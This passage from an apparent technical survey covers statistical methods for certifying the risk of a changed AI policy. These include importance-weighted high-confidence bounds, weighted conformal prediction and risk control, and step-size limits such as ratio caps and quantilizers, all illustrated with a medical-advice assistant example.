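If all the harm is in referrals, the empirical Bernstein bound meets the 5% tolerance and the simplest method does not. If it is all in direct advice, every harmful record has the largest weight, as the simplest method assumes, so that method does better than the others. Recent guarantees still differ in how they use the weights. The error term in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) grows in proportion to W, while *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses the sum of the squared weights.

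Cortes and colleagues also cover a choice among several candidates, which removes the winner's curse. If the developers replace ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ), the bound holds for all k candidates at once. With δ = 0.05 and 20 candidates, the logarithm doubles from 3 to 6, so the developers need twice as many records for the same margin. When the weights have no maximum and only the average squared weight is finite, the margin in the paper's theorem shrinks roughly like n^(−3/8), and halving it takes more than six times as much data instead of four.

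### One inequality for a whole threshold

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for thresholds. Suppose clinicians rate the severity of the error in each recorded answer, and the developers want a severity limit that at most 5% of the new assistant's answers exceed. They sort the records from least to most severe and set the limit where the cumulative weight reaches 95% of the total. Pournaderi's theorem is about prediction sets when the inputs change, but its proof uses only the likelihood ratio between two distributions, so the theorem also applies here, provided that an answer's severity doesn't depend on which assistant gave it.

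The proof needs only one concentration inequality:

1. Suppose the estimated limit is too low, so that more than α + γ of the new assistant's answers exceed it. The estimate must then lie below q, the true level that a share α + γ of those answers exceed. This q is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the records.
2. Records at or below the estimated limit hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, by construction. Records below q must therefore hold at least that much.
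3. Give each record the value U = w · (1 − (1 − α)) = w · α if its severity is below q, and U = −w · (1 − α) otherwise. Step 2 then means that the average of U is at least zero.
4. The true mean of U is at most −γ. A too-low limit therefore requires an average of n independent bounded terms to exceed its mean by at least γ, and Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality limits the probability of that.

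An earlier proof by Pournaderi and Xiang bounded the error at every threshold at once. The bound contained an unknown constant, so it showed how the error shrinks, but nobody could use it to certify a system.

To use the new bound, the developers aim for a stricter share, α − γ, and choose γ so that the failure probability is δ. If γ reaches α, the target share is zero and the limit is vacuous because it equals the highest possible severity. For α = δ = 0.05 and W = 4, Pournaderi calculates that the Hoeffding version stops being vacuous at 9,600 records and the Bernstein version at 1,100.

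For these values of α and δ and any W, Hoeffding's bound requires about 600 · W² records and Bernstein's about 270 · W. With 1,000 records, the developers can therefore certify something about a policy with W up to 1.3 using Hoeffding's bound and up to 3.7 using Bernstein's.

### Replacing the largest weight with a tail average

The variance of U comes mainly from the records above q, which represent the most severe 5% or so of the new assistant's answers. The Bernstein version above assumes that all of those answers have weight W, but the new policy may not give that many answers with such a high weight. Pournaderi therefore replaces W in the main term with a tail average T, the mean likelihood ratio over the 5% of the new policy's behaviour where the ratio is highest. The variance is then at most

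α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) · α · T.

In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old data and about 1% of the new population, and nothing else differs. The largest weight is 21, but chi-squared is only 0.2. The 5% of the new population with the highest weights includes the subgroup, at 21, and about four times as many ordinary cases, at close to 1. T is therefore 5.2. The variance limit is 0.24, compared with 1.0 when W is used.

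The dose-naming assistant has the same structure, with a weight of 100 on 1% of its answers. For all three cases, Pournaderi's formulas give the number of records at which each bound stops being vacuous.

| | Rare subgroup | Bolder assistant | Dose-naming assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight W | 21 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 + χ² | 1.2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Tail average T | 5.2 | 4 | 20.8 |
| Records needed, Hoeffding | 264,000 | 9,600 | 6 million |
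| Records needed, Bernstein with W | 5,700 | 1,100 | 27,000 |
| Records needed, Bernstein with T | 670 | 500 | 2,700 |

40% of the bolder assistant's answers have a weight of 4, so its tail average equals W. Its result still improves in the last row because the refined formula has smaller secondary terms, which also account for part of the gain in the other two columns.

These calculations take W, χ² and T as known. Developers can estimate χ² and T from unlabelled answers, but must then reserve part of δ for the chance that those estimates are wrong. W is harder to estimate because weights outside the sample may be larger than any in it.

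For the insulin pump, W doesn't exist, because the ratio between a bell curve and a shifted copy of it has no upper limit. Pournaderi gives a cruder bound that uses only chi-squared, with a margin of √((1 + χ²) / nδ). At α = δ = 0.05, this bound stops being vacuous at about 22,000 records for a shift of one standard deviation, 440,000 for two and 65 million for three.

### The cost that no threshold rule avoids

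Better inequalities can't fully solve this problem. Two possible worlds can differ slightly in how often answers contain severe errors, with the biggest differences in the answers that have large weights. The old assistant rarely gives those answers, so its records look much the same in both worlds, even though the new assistant, which gives them often, has a different share of severe errors in each. No method can use such records to choose the right severity limit for both worlds.

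Pournaderi turns this into a theorem about every method that picks a single threshold, including randomized ones. For any such method, there is a distribution of severity for which the share of answers above the chosen limit misses α by at least

√((1 + χ²) · α(1 − α) / n) / (4√2)

with probability at least 1/4. If the method also guarantees safety, it must sometimes err by this much on the cautious side. Apart from the constant, the formula is the standard error of a share α measured on n/(1 + χ²) direct observations. That number is the effective sample size, so the ESS formula, loose as it is for a particular estimate, does describe a limit on what threshold methods can achieve in the worst case.

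Cortes and colleagues had already proved a lower bound that depends on chi-squared, but only for the plain weighted average. Their proof uses a loss that always equals 1, for which dividing by the sum of the weights would remove the error.

The theorem is more informative about how the error grows than about how large it is. For the bolder assistant and 1,000 records, the unavoidable error is 0.17 percentage points, while the margin Pournaderi can guarantee is about 3.5 points. The theorem also requires a minimum number of records, about 25,000 for the dose-naming assistant. Nobody knows whether some other method could avoid the tail average. Pournaderi shows only that the weighted percentile can't if the most severe errors occur exactly where the ratio is highest.

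### Discarding records or clipping their weights

Park and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, avoid weighted averages by keeping each record with probability w/W and discarding the rest. The remaining records are an ordinary sample from the new policy, so an exact binomial limit applies. On average n/W records remain, which is 250 of 1,000 for the bolder assistant and 10 of 1,000 for the dose-naming one.

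For the bolder assistant, this method keeps all 100 advice answers and about 150 of the 900 referrals. If all the harm is in advice, the limit is about 6.7%, almost the same as the simplest method gives. If all the harm is in referrals, the method typically keeps one to three of the 10 harmful answers, and the limit is 2% to 3%, compared with 4.7% from the empirical Bernstein bound. The binomial calculation is exact, which can more than make up for discarding three quarters of the data. But the result depends on the random draw. When the harm is all in referrals, there is a 16% chance that the method keeps no harmful answers, and the limit is then 1.2%. The guarantee no longer holds if developers repeat the draw until they like the result.

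Weighted learn-then-test, which Pournaderi attributes to Almeida and colleagues, keeps every record. It tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first one it can't show to be safe. Because the order is fixed in advance, each test can use the full δ. But the weighted losses still range up to W. With W = 21 and 5,000 records, the range term in the empirical Bernstein test by itself uses up 3.6 percentage points of a 5% tolerance.

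Clipping replaces every weight w above a level c with c. This reduces the range of the weights, but the estimate now leaves out some of the new policy's behaviour. The missing share is the average, over all records, of the amount by which w exceeds c, counted as zero where it doesn't. All of that behaviour could be harmful, so a valid upper limit on risk has to include the whole missing share.

| | Clipping level | Missing share |
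|---|---|---|
| Dose-naming assistant, W = 100 | 1 | 0.99 points |
| Rare subgroup, W = 21 | 1 | 1.0 point |
| Rare subgroup, W = 21 | 5 | 0.8 points |
| Bolder assistant, W = 4 | 2 | 20 points |

Clipping adds little to the risk bound when the new policy changes only a small part of its behaviour, even if the weights there are large. For the dose-naming assistant, the developers can ignore the weights and add the total variation, 0.99 percentage points, to the 1.7% binomial limit on the old risk. This gives a bound of 2.7%, which meets the tolerance with only 1,000 records. Clipping does not help with the bolder assistant, which changes too much of its behaviour.

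More data doesn't reduce the missing share, so clipping becomes less attractive as the number of records grows. No single method gave the tightest valid limit in all of Pournaderi's simulations. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) extends clipping to ratios that have no maximum and must be learned from data. It estimates the missing share and makes the target stricter by that amount.

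Many practitioners clip weights without any such correction. Cortes and colleagues tried this when training a classifier on simulated data. Clipping made no difference until they clipped the largest 1% of the weights, and then the classifier got worse. They expected clipping to help less when large weights reflect a real difference between the distributions than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio.

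### Where the approach began

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, applied these inequalities to whole sequences of actions, whose weights are products of many ratios. They sought a lower bound on performance, measured as a return between 0 and 1. In a simplified version of Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, each sequence had up to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, but the largest in 100,000 recorded sequences was around 316.

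| Method | 95% lower limit on return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Their clipped empirical Bernstein bound | 0.154 |

The reweighted estimate was 0.191. The first two limits are below 0, the lowest possible return, so they are vacuous despite the large sample. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest recorded value instead of the largest possible one. The paper's own bound uses a twentieth of the data to choose a level at which to clip the weighted returns (about 100 was best here), and computes the limit from the rest.

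A lower limit on the average return needs no correction for clipping, because clipping can only lower the average. Clipping also lowers the estimated risk, so an upper limit on risk could be too low without a correction. Developers can get this correction automatically by calculating a lower limit on the share of harmless answers, since everything clipped off then counts as harmful.

Their other test simulated advertising on a large company's website. The old policy got clicks on 0.38% of advertisements and the new one on 0.43%. They needed 2 million recorded sequences to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better at all. The lower limit that Hoeffding's inequality gave for the number of clicks per sequence never rose above −22.

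*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three authors, presents a complete procedure built around such bounds. The procedure uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and the rest for a single safety test. If the candidate fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place. On Mountain Car, the version with a strict guarantee found an improvement with 900 sequences. It found one with 400 when cross-validation also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy.

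Versions based on a t-test or on bootstrapping (resampling the records many times) needed less data, in some cases only 50 sequences. They rely on approximations that can fail when the weights are heavy-tailed. On Mountain Car, however, all versions wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, well below the 5% allowed. The tests used small problems with short sequences, so the low data requirements don't carry over to long answers from a language model.

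Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), treated evaluation and improvement together. Thomas and other researchers later generalized the design under the name "Seldonian algorithms". The user defines the undesirable behaviour and the acceptable failure probability, and the algorithm must either meet that requirement or return no solution.

Later work mostly tightened the bounds or extended them to new settings. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combined bootstrapping with learned models of the environment, but its guarantees are only approximate. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) applied the empirical Bernstein bound to agents that explore while they learn.

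Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, study an agent that updates its policy from round to round using its own data. Their margin covers the largest underestimate of risk across all the candidate policies, so the agent may choose any policy that passes. They estimate the margin by bootstrapping, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it is not exact for developers with a fixed set of 1,000 records.

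### Other estimators and missing overlap

A common reply to these limits is that better estimators need fewer records. A doubly robust estimator combines reweighting with a model m(x, a) that predicts the loss. It averages the model's predictions over the new policy's answers and then uses the records to correct them:

R̂ = average over the records of [ Σₐ π(a|x) · m(x, a) + w · (ℓ − m(x, a)) ].

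With the correction, the estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right. It can also greatly reduce the variance when the model predicts harm well.

If the model can't predict which answers are harmful, the gain is small. Suppose 10% of the bolder assistant's direct advice is harmful, and the model correctly predicts a 10% risk for all direct advice and no risk for referrals. The variance of the weighted terms then falls by only 9%. The margin for the worst case can grow, because the correction can now be negative and its range doubles from W to 2W.

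None of this removes the need for overlap. In the earlier example, 3% of the new assistant's answers took a form that the old one never produced. The records contain no such answers, so the risk estimate for them relies entirely on the model's prediction. If the model predicts a 1% risk and all of them are harmful, the estimate of overall risk is almost 3 percentage points too low. The records would be identical if all of those answers were harmless, so a bound that is valid in both cases, without further assumptions, must allow for the full 3 points. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) similarly considers the worst environment to prove a lower bound on the squared error of any estimator.

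Current doubly robust methods explicitly assume overlap. For example, *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) makes this assumption and divides the model's error for each person by the estimated probability of the treatment that person received. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the method multiplies the error by 1,000.

Self-normalized estimators divide the weighted losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that it is biased but can have much lower variance. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives a high-confidence bound for this estimator that was tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real data. However, the lower bound with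 1 + χ² still applies to Pournaderi's weighted percentile, which is also self-normalized.

Without overlap, an average weight below 1 would reveal the problem, but self-normalizing also hides this sign. In the example with 3% new answers, if the covered answers have a risk of 1%, the self-normalized estimate approaches 1% as the developers collect more records, while the true risk could be as high as 3.97%.

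Some methods replace overlap with an assumption about how harm varies between actions. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) derives confidence bounds without importance weights by assuming that the function predicting future reward is smooth in a specific mathematical sense. This may be reasonable for insulin doses, where 5.1 units probably acts much like 5.0. It is harder to defend for written medical answers, because moving a decimal point barely changes the text but can make the dose ten times larger.

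## Theory on conformal guarantees when the agent changes the data

High-confidence risk bounds apply to a policy as a whole, while conformal methods can evaluate each new answer as it arrives, using that answer's own likelihood ratio. The usual conformal guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and new answers, but it can remain informative at much larger ratios than high-confidence bounds can.

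### Intervals from ranked errors

Suppose that clinicians rate the harm of each answer from 0 to 10, and the developers have a model that predicts this rating. They want an interval around each prediction that contains the real rating 95% of the time. Split conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) describe in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, takes four steps:

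1. Train the predictive model on separate data.
2. For each of the 1,000 calibration records, compute the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted rating and the real one.
3. Sort the errors and take the 951st smallest.
4. For a new answer, report the predicted rating plus or minus that error.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the records is equally likely. The new answer's error is then equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so it is among the lowest 951 with probability 951/1,001, or just over 95%. A poor model gives wide intervals, but they are still valid.

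The number 951 comes from counting the new answer as an extra record with an infinite error, because nobody knows its real error yet. This hardly matters with 1,000 records, but with only 18, the new answer would make up 1/19 of the total, or 5.3%. The recorded errors would then cover less than 95%, so the interval would be infinite. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 records.

### The ratio at which an interval becomes infinite

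A new policy breaks exchangeability because its answers come from a different distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each record a share of the total in proportion to its likelihood ratio. The new answer gets a share too:

share of the new answer = w_new / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new).

Its error is still set at infinity. The developers add up the shares, starting from the smallest error, and stop at the first error where the sum reaches 95%. This works under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the outcome for a given input does not. Here the input is a question together with its answer, and the outcome is the harm rating. The developers only need to know the ratios up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels.

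The recorded errors hold whatever share the new answer doesn't. If the new answer's share is above α, they hold less than 1 − α, and no finite error is large enough. This happens when

w_new > (w₁ + … + wₙ) · α / (1 − α).

The ratios average 1 under the safe policy, so their sum is about n and the ceiling is about nα/(1 − α), or 52.6 for 1,000 records and α = 0.05. The interval widens as the ratio approaches this ceiling.

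| Ratio of the new answer | Its share of the total | Recorded error that the interval must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95.1st weighted percentile |
| 4 | 0.4% | 95.4th |
| 20 | 2.0% | 96.9th |
| 40 | 3.8% | 98.8th |
| 52 | 4.9% | 99.9th |
| 100 | 9.1% | None is large enough |

The bolder assistant's largest ratio is 4, far below the ceiling. The dose-naming assistant gets ordinary intervals for the 99% of its answers that don't name a dose. Doses have a ratio of 100, so their intervals are almost always infinite. Making them finite would take about 1,900 records. Even then, the intervals could miss every dose and still meet the 95% target, because doses make up only 1% of the answers.

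For the insulin pump, whose ratios have no maximum, the share of doses above the ceiling grows with the shift. These figures assume that the recorded ratios average 1. At larger shifts, the ratios in a typical sample average less than 1, which lowers the ceiling.

| Shift in standard deviations | Infinite intervals, 1,000 records | Infinite intervals, 1 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Practically none |
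| 2 | 16% | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 57% | 1.7% |

With exact ratios, the guarantee holds at every distance. At worst it becomes vacuous, when all of a policy's answers are above the ceiling and so get infinite intervals. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, point out that the guarantee also holds without overlap, because an answer the old policy could never have given has an infinite ratio and therefore gets an infinite interval.

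The ceiling of 52.6 is much higher than the limit for the high-confidence threshold bounds, which are vacuous with 1,000 records once the largest weight exceeds 3.7. The gap exists mostly because the conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds only on average over calibration samples and test points. When Tibshirani and colleagues repeatedly split a data set on aircraft-wing noise, the coverage of weighted intervals varied about as much as that of unweighted intervals built from only as many records as the effective sample size.

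### When the policy depends on the calibration data

The ordinary weights assume that the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration records. The 1,000 held-out answers satisfy this at first. But labelled answers are expensive, and an agent that improves itself would normally learn from all of them. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study the same difficulty in protein engineering, where engineers train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose new ones. They define feedback covariate shift by three steps:

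1. The safe policy produces the records.
2. The records determine the new policy, through any procedure that ignores their order.
3. The new policy produces an action, whose outcome depends on the action in the same way as before.

To weight a record correctly, the developers have to work out which policy the agent would have learned if that record and the new case had been swapped, and use that policy's probability in the ratio.

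Suppose the agent raises the probability of naming a dose from 0.01% to 1%, unless its records contain a harmful dose. They contain exactly one, so the agent does not change its policy and the ordinary weight of every record is 1. Without the harmful dose, it would have raised the probability. If the new case is a harmless referral, the feedback weight of the harmful dose is therefore 100, and its share of the total weight is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. If the model's error on that record was its largest, the interval must extend far enough to include that error. With ordinary weights, the record would have a share of 0.1% and the developers could ignore it.

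Fannjiang and colleagues prove that these weights give valid coverage for any learning algorithm, but the method requires a lot of retraining. Since nobody knows the new answer's rating, the developers must try every possible value and, for each one, retrain with each record left out in turn. For ratings from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, they must train 1,001 · 101, or about 101,000, models. Some simple models, such as ridge regression, need only 1,001, because their predictions change linearly with the assumed rating.

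Even 1,001 training runs are infeasible for a language model. Developers can avoid them by using one part of the data for training and the other for calibration, which reduces the problem to ordinary covariate shift. Fannjiang and colleagues also note that the ordinary weights approximate the feedback weights well when changing one record barely changes the policy.

### Several rounds of change

Splitting the data solves the problem for one round. If the agent then acts, learns from the results and acts again, later policies depend on earlier records in more complicated ways. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, handle this with a more general definition of the weights. Imagine that someone hands the developers all the records, including the new one, without their order. The weight of a record is the probability that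 it came last:

weight of record i = (total probability of all orders ending in i) / (total probability of all orders).

In a simple example, two of three answers are referrals and one is direct advice. The safe assistant, which gives direct advice 10% of the time, produced the first two answers, and a new version produced the third. One possible new version gives direct advice 40% of the time, whatever the earlier answers were. Another gives it 40% of the time after two referrals, but 70% of the time if the earlier answers include direct advice.

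| Last answer | Fixed new policy | Policy that reacts to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.648 | 2 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.648 |
| First referral | 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.108 | 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.054 |
| Second referral | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| Weight of the advice | 75% | 86% |

The factor of 2 comes from the two possible orders of the other answers. For the fixed policy, the result matches the ordinary likelihood ratios of 4 for advice and 0.67 for each referral. The reacting policy makes a final referral less likely, so advice gets more weight.

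With these weights, the coverage guarantee holds for any joint distribution of the data that has a probability density. Computing them generally requires knowing that distribution and evaluating it for every order of the records, and the number of orders of 1,001 records has more than 2,500 digits. The calculation is easier when the agent changes only its own policy, because the probability of each outcome given its action is then the same in every order and cancels. This leaves only action probabilities, which the agent can compute. The order of the first 1,000 records also doesn't matter, because they all came from the same policy.

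The number of terms is then (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t) after t rounds. With 1,000 initial records, there are about a thousand terms after one round, a million after two, a billion after three and 10¹⁵ after five. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights from only the most recent few rounds. The approximation performed well in their simulations, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

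Correct weights can't make up for missing data, and some of the intervals in the 2024 paper were infinite because the agent had moved too far from the validated data. Restricting the agent's action probabilities kept the intervals finite. The paper describes a general conflict, because controlling a system changes it, while statistics requires consistency.

### Choosing a policy by its intervals

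In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues explain that the intervals lose their guarantee when someone uses them to decide how far the agent should move. They call this "prescriptive" use, as opposed to "descriptive" use, which applies the intervals to a policy that is already fixed. Prescriptive use makes the policy depend on the calibration data in a further way that the weights don't account for. Fannjiang and colleagues nevertheless recommend choosing how far to move from the intervals in protein design, where engineers can compare how predicted quality and interval width both grow as they search more aggressively.

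This is another case of the winner's curse, because the selected intervals are narrow by chance. Suppose the developers calibrate intervals for 20 policies whose outcomes are equally predictable, then deploy the policy with the narrowest intervals. If sampling errors were independent across policies, those intervals would contain the real rating about 94% of the time with an effective sample size of 1,000, and about 90% of the time with an effective sample size of 50.

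Using intervals to screen single answers can do more damage. Suppose the agent proposes many answers but gives patients only the 10% whose intervals look safest. The intervals may miss the real rating for 5% of all proposals. If all of those misses are among the answers given, half of the answers patients receive have ratings outside their intervals.

### Wrong or estimated weights

Lei and Candès also give a simple bound for inexact ratios. If ŵ is the ratio that the developers use and w is the true one, both scaled to average 1, coverage is at least

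1 − α − ½ · (average of |ŵ − w| under the safe policy).

This is because the wrong ratios would be correct for some other policy. The intervals reach their target coverage under that policy, and the last term is the total variation distance between it and the real one. If the developers believe that the bolder assistant gives advice 35% of the time but the true figure is 40%, they can lose up to 5 percentage points of coverage. With a 95% target, the miss rate could then rise from 5% to 10%.

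Using no weights means setting every ŵ to 1, and coverage can then fall by as much as the total variation distance between the safe and new policies. Unweighted intervals guarantee only 65% coverage for the bolder assistant but 94% for the dose-naming one. For the dose-naming assistant, the developers can give up 1 point of guaranteed coverage to get intervals that are always finite, although the additional 1% of cases left uncovered may all be ones where the assistant names a dose.

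Lei and Candès show that when the probabilities of treatment are estimated from records, coverage approaches the target with enough data if either these probabilities or the predicted range of outcomes is accurate. Coverage can still fall short in small samples. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) simulated a change in how common each outcome is and estimated the weights from 100 old and 100 new cases. Coverage fell well below the 90% target even though the estimated weights were unbiased. They recommend computing a region that contains the true weights with high probability and making the prediction sets large enough to allow for any weights in that region.

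Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the likelihood ratio altogether. The developers choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each record before seeing the data, and the new case gets a weight of 1. If the records are independent, the loss of coverage is at most

2 · Σ wᵢ · TV(record i, new case) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Giving recent records more weight suits an agent that changes slowly, because its recent records resemble its present behaviour. If its policy drifts by a total variation of 0.0001 per record, independently of what the records contain, then 1,000 equally weighted records can leave coverage below its target by up to 10 percentage points. If each record counts 1% less than the one after it, the limit falls to 2 points, and the effective sample size is about 200. Faster discounting reduces the limit further, but beyond 5% per record the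 new case has more than 5% of the total weight and the interval is infinite. Barber and colleagues mention the extreme case in which every record has a weight of zero, where no coverage is lost but the interval is uninformative.

They also prove a stronger version of the bound that compares the prediction errors instead of the raw data. If a new assistant phrases everything differently, the total variation distance between its answers and the old assistant's could be close to 1. But if clinicians' ratings are just as predictable as before, the errors have the same distribution and no coverage is lost. The developers can't confirm this without ratings of the new assistant's answers.

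### Controlling average harm

An interval for a harm rating doesn't directly limit the average harm. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal argument to the average of any bounded loss that never rises as a setting becomes more cautious. For example, if a filter blocks answers above some level of predicted harm, the loss can be 1 when a harmful answer gets through and 0 otherwise. Making the filter stricter never increases this loss.

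The developers choose the least cautious setting at which

(sum of recorded losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the largest loss the unseen answer could have. With 1,000 records and a 5% tolerance, the filter may let through at most 49 of the recorded harmful answers. In the proof, someone who also knows the unseen answer's loss picks the least cautious setting at which all 1,001 losses average at most α. By symmetry, the unseen answer's expected loss at that setting is at most α. The developers assumed the largest possible loss, so their setting is at least as cautious and its loss can't be higher. Under mild conditions, the risk is also at least α − 2/(n + 1), which puts it between 4.8% and 5% here.

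For a shifted policy, Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each recorded loss by its ratio and assign the new answer the maximum loss, weighted by its own ratio, w_new. With 1,000 records whose ratios sum to 1,000, the weighted harm in the records may be at most 50 − 0.95 · w_new. This limit reaches zero when w_new is 52.6, the same ceiling as before. Above that, even records with no harm are not enough, and the rule uses its most cautious setting, which blocks the answer.

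The bolder assistant passes this test without any filter. Even if all 10 harmful records are direct advice, their weighted total is 40, which is below the allowance of 46.2 for an answer with a ratio of 4. The same assistant failed under the high-confidence bounds on the same records because those bounds also protect against an unlucky calibration sample.

Monotonicity is the requirement that caution never increases the loss. Without it, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a system has 250,000 settings, each with a true risk of 50% and losses independent of the others'. With 20 records and a tolerance of 10%, a setting passes if at most one recorded answer is harmful. Each setting has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing, so at least one will almost certainly pass, and it will harm half the patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the risk can come arbitrarily close to the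 maximum loss in this way.

One repair is to replace each record's loss at a given setting with its worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This keeps the guarantee but can be very conservative. Applying the same replacement to the average loss is less conservative, but the known guarantee then holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

A rule that sets how far an agent may move can't rely on monotonicity, because it changes only the probability of each answer, not the harm that answer does. Moving back towards the safe policy can even increase the average harm, for example if the old assistant's referrals delay urgent treatment. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the standard proof uses monotonicity only to establish stability, meaning that one extra record can't change the chosen setting in a harmful way. Prinster and colleagues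 also use a form of stability to extend the guarantee to policies.

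## Step-size rules derived from worst-case bounds

To limit how far an agent may move, developers can take an upper bound on its new risk, equate it to their risk tolerance and solve for the distance. The rule uses only the old policy's risk and the old and new policies' action probabilities. It holds for every policy within the limit at once, so the winner's curse doesn't arise. However, the limit has to be small enough to keep risk within the tolerance under the worst arrangement of harm that the bound permits.

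### Four distances and one tolerance

For an old risk R(π₀) and a tolerance α, the two elementary bounds limit the largest weight to α / R(π₀), called the ratio cap β, and the total variation to α − R(π₀). In the earlier example, with an old risk of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, these limits are 5 and 0.04.

By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), total variation stays within the 0.04 limit if the KL divergence is at most 2 · 0.04², or 0.0032.

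The chi-squared limit comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Weights average 1 under the safe policy, so the change in risk is the covariance of weight and loss:

R(π) − R(π₀) = average of (w − 1)(ℓ − R(π₀)) under the safe policy ≤ √(χ² · variance of ℓ).

A loss between 0 and 1 with an average of 1% has a variance of at most 0.01 · 0.99, or 0.0099. The risk therefore rises by at most 4 percentage points if the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.04² / 0.0099, or about 0.16.

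The four limits are in different units, so the table shows how often each one allows the new assistant to give direct advice, or name a dose, if nothing else in its behaviour changes.

| Rule | Limit | Direct advice, from 10% | Naming a dose, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 5 | 50% | 0.05% |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 14% | 4% |
| KL divergence by Pinsker | 0.0032 | 12.5% | 0.17% |
| KL divergence, exact | 0.041 | 19.6% | 1.1% |
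| Chi-squared | 0.16 | 22% | 0.41% |

The exact KL limit is 13 times Pinsker's because Pinsker's inequality doesn't take into account that harm is rare. The KL divergence between two policies is at least the divergence between their chances of causing harm. For chances of 5% and 1%, that is 0.05 · ln 5 + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.99), or 0.041, so any policy with a smaller divergence meets the tolerance. The dose-naming assistant, at 0.036, is within the exact limit but far above Pinsker's.

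None of the limits except Pinsker's can be raised, because a single policy reaches all the others at a risk of exactly 5%. This policy makes every harmful answer five times as likely and every other answer 4% less likely. It has a largest weight of 5, a total variation of 0.04, a KL divergence of 0.041 and a chi-squared of 0.16. The rules give different results for other policies because total variation, KL and chi-squared measure the total amount of change, which must stay small in case all of it falls on the harmful 1% of answers. A ratio cap lets the policy change nearly all of its behaviour, as long as no single answer becomes much more common.

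The order reverses for rare actions. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that if an action has a small probability p under the old policy, a fixed chi-squared limit lets the new policy raise it to a value proportional to √p, while a fixed KL limit allows a value proportional to 1/ln(1/p). A ratio cap allows β · p, and total variation allows the same increase of 4 percentage points however rare the action was. If the safe assistant does something once in 100 million answers, the new one may do it in up to 0.000005% of answers under the ratio cap, 0.004% under chi-squared, 0.35% under exact KL and 4% under total variation.

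A safer starting point also raises the ratio cap and the chi-squared limit much more than the total variation limit. If the old risk were 0.1%, the cap would rise from 5 to 50 and the chi-squared limit from 0.16 to 2.4, but the total variation limit would rise only from 0.04 to 0.049. Using the 1.7% upper limit on the old risk lowers the cap from 5 to 2.9, the chi-squared limit from 0.16 to 0.065, and the total variation limit from 0.04 to 0.033.

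### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the ratio cap to make AI agents safer when their designers have left something out of the utility function they maximize. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would probably take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of following the base distribution, which means at most 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. With the medical assistant's numbers, q can be as low as 20%.

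The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the harm is. The bound holds for every non-negative cost, including costs nobody thought of, provided the base distribution rarely incurs them. A quantilizer also achieves the highest stated utility possible under a cap of 1/q, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches 1. At q = 20%, its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 5, or about 1.6, which is 500 times Pinsker's limit.

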